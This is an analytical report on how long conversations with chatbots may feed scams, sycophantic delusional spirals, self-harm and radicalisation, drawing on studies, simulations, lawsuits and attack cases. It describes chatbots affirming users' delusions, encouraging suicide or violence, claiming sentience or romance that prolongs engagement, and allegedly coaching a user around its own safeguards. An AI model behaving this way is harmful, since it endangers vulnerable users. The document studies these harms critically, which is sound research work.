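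Gressel and colleagues propose detectors that follow a conversation over days and look for a pattern, such as rapidly growing intimacy followed by a turn to money. However, few parties see the whole pattern. The scammer usually tries to move the target from a social network to a private messaging app, and a senior colleague may take over for the final stage. The company that runs the model might then see only a warm friendship, but it could notice a single customer maintaining hundreds of such friendships at once.

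False alarms are another problem, because most affectionate conversations are genuine. Suppose one in 1,000 is a scam, and a detector catches 90% of scams and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would flag 90 scams and about 1,000 innocent ones. A detector this accurate could justify warning the user, but not blocking the conversation.

The seven-day study offers some reason to think that a warning could help. Only one volunteer realized on their own that a partner was an AI, according to Greenberg. But when the researchers told volunteers that one of their two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, but guessing would have given only about 11 correct answers, so most volunteers had evidently noticed something. Real targets would find it harder, since nobody can tell them for certain that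 one of their friends is an AI, and a human scammer would show no signs of being one.

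## Mutual reinforcement in delusion and self-harm

In a delusional spiral, a user and a chatbot build up a false belief together. Unlike a scam, this does not require anyone who intends to deceive. In early 2025, an accountant named Eugene Torres began using a chatbot for office tasks. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* that he had no history of mental illness. Within weeks, he believed that he was trapped in a false universe, and he cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice.

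### How agreement can strengthen a belief

The usual explanation is a feedback loop. The user mentions a suspicion, perhaps tentatively, and a sycophantic model affirms it. The user takes the agreement as confirmation and states the suspicion more firmly, and the model affirms that too. A friend or relative might object, but nobody else is in the conversation. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) names the pattern after an old psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share.

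A similar loop can deepen despair. In *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) give the example of a depressed user who expresses hopelessness and self-blame. The chatbot replies that withdrawing from others is understandable. The user feels understood, withdraws further and returns with a bleaker account, which the chatbot also validates.

A simple calculation shows how quickly a chatbot's repeated agreement could strengthen a belief. Suppose a man thinks there is a 1% chance that his neighbours are spying on him, which is odds of 1 to 99. He tells a chatbot about a van parked outside, and it replies that his suspicion makes sense. He assumes that the chatbot would be 1.5 times as likely to say this if the neighbours really were spying. He therefore multiplies his odds by 1.5, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in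 the light of evidence, and does the same after every agreeing reply.

| Agreeing replies | Odds that the neighbours are spying | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 99 | 1.5% |
| 6 | 11 to 99 | 10% |
| 12 | 130 to 99 | 57% |
| 23 | 11,223 to 99 | 99% |

His arithmetic is correct, but he has misjudged the evidence. A chatbot that agrees with everything would have given the same replies if the neighbours were innocent, so its agreement should leave his belief at 1%. Even if the first reply carried some information, the next eleven mostly repeat the same judgment. Counting all twelve as one piece of evidence would raise his belief only to 1.5%.

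This mistake is easier to make in a conversation than with a static message. An article about spying neighbours might also raise the man's suspicion, but he would probably not count it as new evidence each time he reread it. The chatbot words each reply differently and fits it to the latest detail, so even the twelfth reply can seem like new evidence. Other people can have the same effect, though. Chandra and colleagues point to co-rumination, in which teenage friends repeatedly validate each other's negative thoughts and become more anxious and depressed. Unlike a friend, a chatbot is available at any hour and does not get tired of the subject.

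### A formal model of the loop

Chandra and colleagues modeled this explanation mathematically. A simulated user starts out 50% confident that a claim, such as "vaccines are safe", is true. In each of 100 rounds, the user voices an opinion for or against the claim, chosen at random in proportion to their current belief. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one of them. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion the user just voiced, making it up if necessary.

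The user updates by Bayes' rule but wrongly assumes that the chatbot is impartial, so each report multiplies or divides the odds by 1.5, as in the example of the neighbours. A user who starts at 50% becomes 99% sure of the falsehood once misleading reports outnumber accurate ones by twelve.

The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy and counted how many users reached that point. Hardly any did with an impartial chatbot, but half did with one that was always sycophantic, because the result then depended only on which opinion the user voiced first. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in one reply out of ten misled significantly more users than an impartial one.

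The researchers also simulated a chatbot that made random claims, regardless of the user's opinion. It also misled some users, but at every level they tested, it misled fewer than the sycophantic chatbot did. This comparison bears directly on interactivity because both chatbots were unreliable, but only the sycophantic one adapted its errors to the user.

Two remedies helped but did not solve the problem. When the researchers restricted the sycophantic chatbot to true statements, it could still mislead users by choosing which truths to report. Warning users about sycophancy also reduced the number of spirals, and it worked best against the most sycophantic chatbots, whose flattery was easiest to notice. But real users do not always act on a suspicion that they are being flattered. Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical discovery, both came to suspect their chatbots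 of flattery but continued to spiral.

In the model, even a perfectly logical user can spiral, but the model doesn't measure how often spirals happen. Its user learns about the world only from the chatbot, while most people also have relatives, colleagues and the news. The result also depends on the user starting at 50%. A simulated user who gave an idea a 1% chance would voice it about once in a hundred rounds, and in the other rounds a sycophantic chatbot would support their doubts. An outlandish idea would grow as it does in the table only if the user kept raising it while still thinking it unlikely. People may do this with ideas that frighten or thrill them, which could help explain why so many reported delusions involve persecution or great discoveries.

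### Chat logs from people who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of real delusional spirals. The researchers collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots or whose families had reported it. Many came from a support group. About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o. The researchers used a language model to check every message for 28 features, such as flattery or a claim to be conscious. On a sample of messages, its labels matched the majority label from human raters 78% of the time.

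Signs of sycophancy appeared in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages according to the paper's introduction, but more than 70% according to a figure caption. In 37.5% of messages, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. One chatbot told a user that an idea was "the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". The sycophancy total also includes messages that summarised what the user had just said (36.3%). Counsellors do this too, so the total probably overstates the amount of flattery.

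When the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was, on average, more than twice as long as after other messages. When the chatbot implied that it was sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer. Users and chatbots also echoed each other. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to do so within its next three messages and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

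These patterns fit the idea that such claims keep people talking, but the causation could also run the other way. Someone who is falling in love with a chatbot will write to it more and invite more declarations of love in return.

The researchers checked by hand every message the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts and confirmed 69 in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings in 66% of these cases and discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56%. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

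Another 82 messages expressed thoughts of violence against other people. The chatbot discouraged violence in only 17% of these cases. The paper gives two different figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violence, 33% in one place and 17% in another. All of these percentages are based on few messages, and a handful of users may have written most of them.

The study has no comparison group. The researchers looked only for people who had come to harm and left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. Ordinary users may receive nearly as much flattery. Chandra and colleagues cite an earlier estimate, based on a different measure, that leading models were sycophantic 50% to 70% of the time. If sycophancy is that common and severe delusions are rare, sycophancy cannot cause a spiral by itself. The user's state of mind, the subject or the hours spent talking must matter as well.

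### Simulated conversations

With simulated users, researchers can hold the user constant and vary the chatbot. Weilnhammer and colleagues built a testing system called SIM-VAIL, and *Nature Medicine* published the final version of their study in August 2026. A language model played users with one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as getting the chatbot to confirm a belief or approve a risky action. Each of the 30 simulated users talked to each of nine chatbots three times, producing 810 conversations of up to ten turns. A judge model rated how concerning each reply was, from 1 to 10.

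The scores tended to rise as conversations went on, most steeply for users with mania or psychosis. Some conversations stayed safe, while others worsened gradually, worsened after the first turn, or worsened and then recovered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest scores and Grok 4 the highest. Newer models were generally safer than older ones, except for the Grok models.

Some of the harms would be hard to see in a single reply. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder might ask whether a door handle could have contaminated them, and a chatbot might reassure them that this is very unlikely. That is a sensible answer, but the relief it brings can encourage the person to ask again, and repeated reassurance helps maintain the disorder.

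Rising scores do not prove that there is a loop because, as a peer reviewer pointed out, the chatbots might become more dangerous whatever the user wrote. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Nour, 2026) reports a test made in response. The researchers found 518 conversations in which a chatbot gave a seriously concerning reply with at least one turn still to come, and reran nearly all of them with one message changed. When they made the user's preceding message calmer, the chatbot's reply became safer. When they replaced the concerning reply with a safer one, the chatbot's next five replies were less concerning by 0.4 to 0.7 points on the ten-point scale.

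This is the best experimental evidence that the loop exists on the chatbot's side. Each reply depends on what the user has just written, and one bad reply makes later ones worse. But the effect of a single correction was modest, and the experiment gives little evidence about the user's side of the loop, because the simulated users had instructions to keep pursuing their aim. They became slightly less forceful after a safer reply, but a real person might calm down much more or not at all.

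To check the simulation, 27 clinicians rated samples of the conversations. They gave the users' messages an average of 4.1 out of 5 for realism. Their safety ratings correlated only moderately with the model judge's (0.49), but they agreed with one another even less (0.41). The University of Oxford, where some of the researchers work, cautions that the tests were deliberately adversarial and do not show how often chatbots behave this way in ordinary use.

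In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) simulated each user twice, once with distress alone and once with the same distress and a delusion, such as a belief that self-harm served a spiritual purpose. Some models were up to 4.5 times less likely to direct the user towards help when the delusion was present, even though they recognised the distress about as often.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 affirmed the user's delusion in fewer than 5% of replies, while four open models did so in 41% to 61%. The failures were associated with accepting the user's premises, not with sympathy for their feelings. A chatbot can therefore be kind to a frightened user without agreeing that the neighbours are spying, which is also what clinical guidance recommends for people with psychosis.

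An August 2026 evaluation by the nonprofit Transluce suggests that the leading models have improved. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real chats to make the simulated users more lifelike. According to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk*, the leading models were far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions.

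Most models still helped too readily with farewell notes and fiction about suicide, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. They increasingly combined help and harm in one reply, for example by urging the user to seek support and then writing the note anyway. A request for a short story may look harmless in isolation, so a model often has to use the conversation history to recognise the danger. Although that history can contribute to a spiral, a model that takes it into account can also use it to detect one.

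### What the court cases establish

Lawsuits have publicized the details of several deaths, but courts have settled little about what caused them. In 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that he had become deeply attached to a chatbot that played a fictional character and that the chatbot's design encouraged his dependence. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of the claims proceed and declined to rule at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to his death.

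Character.AI had already announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. Neither that decision nor a settlement is an admission of liability.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after he died by suicide. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) reports that he had talked with ChatGPT for months and that more than 3,000 messages concerned his mental health and suicidal thoughts. The family alleges that the chatbot gave him information about a method and offered to help write a suicide note. OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing that November, arguing that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to seek help and that he had broken its terms of use. It has separately acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations.

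The third case involves a delusion as well as a suicide. In March 2026, the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, sued Google. He alleges that the company's Gemini chatbot posed as his son's wife, drew his son into a delusion and encouraged him to take his own life. Google responded that Gemini had told Jonathan it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times.

If the companies' accounts are accurate, the chatbots in the last two cases repeatedly gave the recommended response and the users died anyway. A test that checked only whether the chatbot ever mentioned a helpline would have passed both conversations. The accounts do not rule out harm from other messages in the same conversations.

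More suits have followed. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families, filed three in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a separate case in which a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death.

State governments have made similar claims. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the October suits mainly accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it was not. The states allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions and promoted, assisted or failed to discourage suicide. They also describe sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as ways of making users dependent. These claims are unproven.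 The eight October complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are not eight independent investigations.

Even a verdict would not necessarily show whether conversation with a chatbot raises harm beyond what fixed content can do. A court has to decide whether a company is liable for what happened to a particular person, but it need not decide whether that person would have been safer with a search engine or a book.

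### Cause or symptom

People in crisis may talk to chatbots more than other people do. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 users are already in crisis and the chatbot has no effect on anyone. If 60% of the people in crisis have long conversations, compared with 10% of everyone else, then 60 of the 1,050 people with long conversations are in crisis (5.7%), as are 40 of the 8,950 people with only short ones (0.4%). Crises would be about 13 times as common among people with long conversations, even though the conversations did no harm.

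Following people over time gives slightly better evidence. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use of chatbots for companionship predicted lower well-being, and reduced contact with other people appeared to be part of the reason. But a bereavement or a breakup could also leave someone with less company, lower well-being and more reason to talk to a chatbot. Almost two thirds of the original participants did not return, and the study's statistical adjustment for this depends on assumptions about who dropped out.

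Conversation may also intensify an existing state of mind. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) draws this conclusion from interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI companions. The same systems intensified good moods in some people and bad moods in others. If this is right, it is too simple to ask whether the illness or the chatbot caused a crisis, because a vulnerable person might have stayed well without the chatbot, while most other users would come to no harm with it.

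### Trials that assign people to chatbots

Randomised trials avoid the problem that people who choose to talk to a chatbot may differ from those who don't. Several trials have lasted for weeks, and on average they found small effects or none. *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, discussed below, tested an app designed to help, but others tested ordinary or companionable chat.

- *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or on their relationships with other people.
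- *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared AI that sought a relationship with the user and AI that avoided one. After a month, the two had no discernible difference in their effects on emotional or social health. The relationship-seeking AI put people in a better mood at first, but this benefit faded over repeated sessions.
- Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, took AI away instead. They assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations, but their mood and wider well-being did not change significantly.

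The last result is surprising because the participants mostly used AI for work. Only about 3% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. The likely explanation is that AI had been replacing contact with other people. Those who stopped for two weeks saw more people in person, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to a chatbot. However, participants knew which group they were in and may have expected to feel better without AI.

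A chatbot that displaces conversations with other people could make a delusional spiral worse, even if it were no more sycophantic than a friend, because the user would have fewer chances to hear an objection. But a search engine that answers every question could displace those conversations too, so this effect does not depend entirely on interactivity.

None of these trials can rule out rare, severe harm. If none of 600 participants developed a delusion, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 200. If 1 person in 1,000 would have a crisis during the study without a chatbot and 2 in 1,000 would with one, reliably detecting that difference would take roughly 23,500 people in each group. Trials also tend to exclude or closely monitor the people most at risk, for good ethical reasons.

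### When conversation helps

Conversation can also relieve distress. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders used a chatbot designed for therapy. Their symptoms fell significantly more than those of people on a waiting list. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students used a well-being app called Flourish for an average of three and a half days a week. Loneliness fell over the semester among students with and without the app, but faster among those with it.

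These products differ from the chatbots in the lawsuits because their designers built them to improve users' health and tested whether they did. The trials show that weeks of conversation with a machine need not be harmful, but not that a general-purpose chatbot is safe for someone with psychosis.

People on the waiting list received nothing, so a self-help book might have worked as well as the therapy chatbot. Aquilina and colleagues note that reviews found limited evidence that earlier mental health chatbots outperformed active controls, meaning comparison groups that also received some form of help. How much interactivity increases the benefit is therefore almost as uncertain as how much it increases the harm.

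The benefits complicate the choice of safeguards. The simplest response to a suicidal user is to end the conversation, but Morrin warns that this may have drawbacks. In research on crisis lines, people often improve while they stay in contact, and an unplanned disconnection can interrupt that. Nobody has shown that a chatbot's refusal has the same effect, but ending the conversation may not always be the safest option.

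### How common severe harm is

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often chatbots cause delusions or suicides. Chandra and colleagues report that the Human Line Project, a support organisation, had documented almost 300 cases of delusional spiralling, and that press reports had linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatric case notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. Many other cases must go unreported, and in some of the reported ones the person might have become ill anyway.

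In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so those shares came to over half a million and over a million people. But the figures count people who showed signs of a crisis while using ChatGPT, including those who were already in crisis and those whom the chatbot helped. Harm and need could also exceed these figures, because some people conceal their distress and others come to harm without writing anything alarming.

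Morrin stresses that a transcript cannot reveal a person's mental state. Two people can write similar messages even if one is settled and the other is close to a breakdown. Someone can also lose sleep, withdraw from friends and think about little but the chatbot while its replies all remain inoffensive. Morrin proposes that clinicians record suspected cases in a register, ask patients to donate their transcripts and, with consent, link these to health records. The register could show how the conversations of people who became ill differed from those of similar people who did not.

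Morrin also suggests supervised experiments with chatbots that vary in sycophancy. To avoid inducing a delusion, researchers could use a harmless belief, such as a participant's hunch that they have an unusually good memory. One group would discuss the hunch with a chatbot that agreed, another would read a single text supporting it, and a control group would do neither. Comparing how sure each group became would give a multiplier for sycophantic agreement, at least for unimportant beliefs.

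## Chatbots in radicalisation and planned violence

A chatbot can contribute to an attack in two ways. Someone who has already decided to hurt people can use it as an instrument, for example to research a target or draft a plan. Conversation with a chatbot can also influence someone by feeding a grievance or making violence seem justified. Varga (2026), in *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot*, calls this second role an environment, "a room someone walks into" that can change how they think.

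For an attacker who wants information, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is a search engine, so interactivity adds harm only if follow-up questions and tailored answers get the attacker further than searching would. In radicalisation, the process by which a person adopts extremist beliefs and sometimes comes to support violence, influence matters more than information. The alternatives to a chatbot are then propaganda, online forums and other people.

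### Six attacks

Six attacks or attempted attacks come up repeatedly in this debate.

| Attack | Chatbot | Length of contact | Reported role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsor Castle, December 2021 | Replika | 23 days | Encouraged an existing plan |
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | ChatGPT | Unclear | Research on explosives and tactics |
| Palm Springs, California, May 2025 | An AI chat program | Unclear | Research on explosives |
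| Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | ChatGPT | About four to six months | Work on a manifesto and a plan |
| Tira, Israel, 2025 | A chatbot | Unclear | Questions about attack methods |
| Tumbler Ridge, Canada, February 2026 | ChatGPT | Months | Lawsuits allege both practical help and emotional support |

The Windsor case is the best documented, because a judge heard six days of psychiatric evidence before passing sentence. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, who was carrying a loaded crossbow in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He said he was there to kill the Queen. For the previous three weeks he had been talking to "Sarai", a companion he had created on the app Replika. Varga puts the exchange at roughly 5,000 messages, or more than 200 a day.

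The chatbot encouraged Chail. RTÉ reported from the court that it replied "that's very wise" when he wrote that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. It also reassured him when he asked about going ahead earlier than planned (Hilliard, 2023, *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*). One psychiatrist thought Chail's loneliness and depression had made him particularly vulnerable to this encouragement. The prosecution's expert, who disagreed with his colleagues about much else, also thought the chatbot may have strengthened Chail's intentions.

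But the chatbot cannot have given Chail the idea. Hilliard found that Chail had thought of killing the Queen earlier in 2021, before he became psychotic, and had applied for military and police jobs partly to get close to the royal family. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December. He relied on internet searches and online shops for the practical side of the plan.

By his own account, Chail already wanted to avenge a massacre of 1919 and had begun to think of himself as a Sith Lord, a villain from *Star Wars*, around April 2021. This chronology contradicts a common explanation of the case. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), for example, states that sustained interaction turned his fantasy into a belief system in which the killing was a moral act.

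The chatbot may have had more effect on Chail's willingness to die. Hilliard found that by Christmas Chail had the delusion that he was talking to an angel through the app and would join her after death. Chail told a psychiatrist that this reunion was "quite a big motivating factor". It is hard to see how a web page could have had the same effect. But he had also seen or heard imaginary figures since childhood, and three of them, unconnected to the app, had encouraged him too.

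The chatbot may also have helped to stop him. On 11 December, it told him that his purpose was to live. Chail later told police that he remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds and gave himself up as a result. Hilliard accepted that this was why Chail abandoned the plan. A review of only the harmful replies would miss this message, which may have been the most important one in the conversation.

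Most of the 2025 attackers seem to have used chatbots for practical help. On 1 January, a US soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International hotel in Las Vegas after asking ChatGPT for guidance on explosives and tactics, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings. The FBI said an AI chat program was also used to help plan the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs. Varga reports that a 16-year-old in Tira asked a chatbot about methods before trying to attack police officers with a knife.

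In these three cases, a search engine would probably have worked almost as well, since the accounts describe people looking up facts. A chatbot may have saved them time or corrected a misunderstanding, as it did for some novices in the biology trials. Investigators could check this from what the attackers asked after each answer and whether they used the answer.

Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that a 16-year-old in Pirkkala spent months using a chatbot to refine a manifesto and a plan before he stabbed three girls at his school. Varga puts the preparation at six months, while another account puts it at nearly four. Interactivity was probably of some use to him, since a search engine cannot comment on a draft and then on the revised version. Whether it made the attack more likely is less clear, because attackers wrote manifestos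 long before chatbots existed, and someone who works on one for months is already strongly motivated.

### Tumbler Ridge

Varga considers the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the clearest example of a chatbot as an environment. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, including five students at the local secondary school. OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025 for activity related to gun violence. The company banned the account but did not tell the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". She then opened a second account.

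Lawsuits allege that ChatGPT used its memory to build a profile of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's grievances over several months and became her "trusted confidante, collaborator and ally". *ChatGPT wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge, B.C., shooter* (The Canadian Press, 2026) describes an amended complaint alleging that the chatbot repeatedly wrote stories at her request in which she carried out shootings. According to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), an American journalist who obtained some of the conversations found that the chatbot had also taught her how to get around its safeguards.

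No trial has tested the allegations. The government of British Columbia has also sued OpenAI, arguing that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the shooting (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). That argument concerns the company's failure to report the shooter, and it could succeed even if the conversations had no effect on her. The province's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to share the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The company has since lost a bid to keep the logs secret (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*).

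If the allegation about the stories is accurate, ChatGPT cast her as the killer and adapted the stories to her requests. A search engine could have found her violent fiction, but could not have tailored it to her this way. The logs could show whether her requests grew more violent in response to the chatbot's replies or whether her fantasies were already fully formed when she started using it.

Two months before this shooting, *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?* (Allen, 2025) described Chail's case as the only confirmed one in which a chatbot had helped someone to radicalise themselves towards political violence. A case in the French courts suggested something similar. Chail had his plan before he had the chatbot, so even his case is better described as reinforcement. The lawsuit over the death of Jonathan Gavalas, described earlier, also alleges that a chatbot guided him to consider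 a mass-casualty attack, but that claim is unproven too.

### Why private conversation might radicalise

Jonathan Hall, the government's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, brought the idea that chatbots could recruit people to prominence in Britain. In a report to Parliament in July 2025, he wrote that the popularity of "sex-chatbots" was a warning of what "terrorist chatbots" could do. People who become attached to romantic chatbots might also become attached to ones that promote a cause. Hall tried a chatbot on Character.AI whose creator had described it as a senior Islamic State commander. It glorified the group and tried to recruit him.

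Allen finds the warning reasonable but the evidence thin. The popularity of romantic chatbots doesn't show that people would want an extremist one, and the commander seems to have been created as a joke. A user must also seek out such a chatbot and keep returning to it, whereas a human recruiter can approach people. The same problem limits political chatbots. Allen's own trials were still worrying, because a chatbot modelled on the fascist philosopher Julius Evola recommended a real neo-Nazi organisation to him as a place to start.

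A mainstream chatbot doesn't have this recruitment problem, since people already talk to it about other things. Dukić and colleagues at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism, focus on mainstream chatbots. Earlier ISD research found that one-to-one contact matters more to radicalisation than broad exposure to extremist material. Dukić and colleagues argue that a chatbot offers such contact in a "closed loop", a private exchange with nobody else present to object. A user might come across an extremist idea while discussing politics, return to check a suspicion, and later ask for reassurance about acting on it.

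The closed loop also leaves out membership of a movement, which draws people into extremism. Dukić and colleagues note that research on online radicalisation has traditionally focused on communities, where group identity and other members' approval reinforce extremist beliefs. A chatbot can also approve of a belief, but it cannot provide that group identity. Someone who talks only to a chatbot hears neither from relatives who might object nor from comrades who might urge them on, and nobody has measured which absence matters more.

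Varga breaks the argument into five mechanisms. Some depend on conversation more than others, though he does not compare them with fixed content.

| Mechanism | How it is supposed to work | Could fixed content do the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic validation | The chatbot affirms a grievance that friends might question | Partly: propaganda affirms grievances, but not in answer to the reader's own account |
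| Parasocial bonding | The user becomes attached to the chatbot and confides in it | Partly: people also become attached to authors and broadcasters |
| Incremental normalisation | Each extreme statement that goes unchallenged becomes the starting point for the next | Partly: a series of videos can become more extreme, but not in response to the viewer |
| Invisibility | Nobody outside the conversation can see the person changing | Yes: private reading is at least as well hidden |
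| Perceived autonomy of beliefs | The user takes the resulting beliefs for their own reasoning | Least: this depends on the user having contributed to the argument |

The last mechanism is the most distinctive. A person who has supplied half of an argument may defend the conclusion as their own and see no outside influence to reject. Varga infers that programmes designed to discredit a recruiter or movement would then have little to target. This is plausible, and researchers could test it by having people either read an argument or develop it with a chatbot, then asking them where their new opinion came from.

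The invisibility argument is mainly about detection, and Varga may have the comparison backwards, because a chatbot company can see conversations that no librarian or bookseller could. OpenAI's systems flagged the Tumbler Ridge account eight months before the attack, but nobody passed the warning on. Varga writes that no established channel existed for doing so, though some companies do make such reports. Meta, which also runs Facebook and Instagram, said it had contacted police more than 800 times in 2025 about possible threats to schools.

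Varga also has a commercial interest in the problem. He founded Risk Analytics International, where he developed a product that monitors conversations between people and AI for signs of radicalisation. His article recommends that technology platforms monitor conversations for escalation across sessions. His argument may still be right, but it needs independent support. He acknowledges that some of the mechanisms extend ideas from other fields and that the cases do not prove a single causal pathway.

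### How ten chatbots responded to extremist users

ISD used a grant from the UK's AI Security Institute to test part of the argument in a study published in July 2026. Two analysts posed as users interested in antisemitic, misogynistic or anti-migrant ideas. For each subject, they played a curious user, one who already held extreme views and one who wanted to act on them. Each analyst held all nine conversations with each of ten chatbots. Each conversation lasted ten turns, which produced about 1,800 replies in total. The analysts scored each reply from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical risk).

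| Chatbot | Average risk | Change from first to tenth turn | High-risk replies (4 or 5) out of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Grok | 1.3 | +0.1 | 2 |
| ChatGPT | 1.4 | +0.3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1.4 | +0.5 | 2 |
| Character.AI | 1.6 | Not stated | 5 |
| Meta AI | 1.8 | +0.3 | 3 |
| Gemini | 1.9 | Not stated | 14 |
| Replika | 2.2 | +0.8 | 6 |
| Nomi | 2.2 | +1.5 | 22 |
| Arya | 4.2 | 0.0 | 162 |

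Arya is a chatbot from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. Arya gave high-risk replies 90% of the time and often introduced conspiracy theories that the user had not mentioned. The other nine chatbots, which Dukić and colleagues call mainstream, gave 54 high-risk replies out of 1,620, or about 3%.

The average risk among the mainstream chatbots rose from 1.6 in the first turn to 2.1 in the tenth. Even the higher figure is close to the scale's definition of low risk, where a chatbot engages with the topic without endorsing the harmful belief. Nomi, a companion chatbot, accounts for about a third of the rise, while Claude's average did not change. In some conversations, Nomi rejected an extremist claim early on but had adopted it by the tenth turn.

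The average for Arya, the most dangerous chatbot in the test, did not change during conversation either, because it was already high at the start. Much of what Arya offered was ordinary far-right propaganda, which a pamphlet could also contain. Conversation might make that propaganda more convincing, but the test did not measure whether it changed anyone's beliefs.

The rise among the other chatbots is hard to interpret because the analysts' messages also changed over each conversation. Only the first two were fixed. After that, the analysts followed a loose script and wrote their own messages, pressing a chatbot wherever it had validated a harmful idea or contradicted itself. The tenth message was therefore often more probing than the first. Some of the rise may come from what the analysts had learned about each chatbot's weak points rather than from any weakening of its safeguards.

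More extreme requests alone do not seem to explain the rise. Mainstream chatbots averaged 1.7 with users who wanted to act on their beliefs and 1.8 with users who were only curious. But a message that exploits a concession the chatbot has just made may work better than one that is just more extreme. Sending the tenth message to a fresh copy of the chatbot with no conversation history would help show how much of the risk came from the message itself.

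The distinction matters less for predicting what a persistent user could obtain, because real users also notice when a chatbot becomes more compliant and can press further. The rise from 1.6 to 2.1 is a reasonable estimate of the effect of ten turns with a determined user, but it does not show that a chatbot becomes riskier merely because a conversation is long.

Companion chatbots scored 2.0 on average and general-purpose ones 1.5, but the researchers had configured the companions as loyal friends who were judgement-free, edgy and unafraid to speak the truth. A general-purpose chatbot with the same instructions might also have scored higher. Nomi's results also strongly affect the companion average, because the test included only three companions and Nomi produced two thirds of their high-risk replies.

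The type of chatbot and the subject of the test both affect the ranking. Grok 4 had the second-lowest average here but the highest scores for concerning replies in the simulated mental health conversations described earlier. A chatbot that rebuts prejudice well may respond badly to mania, so results from one test of long conversations cannot be assumed to hold for another.

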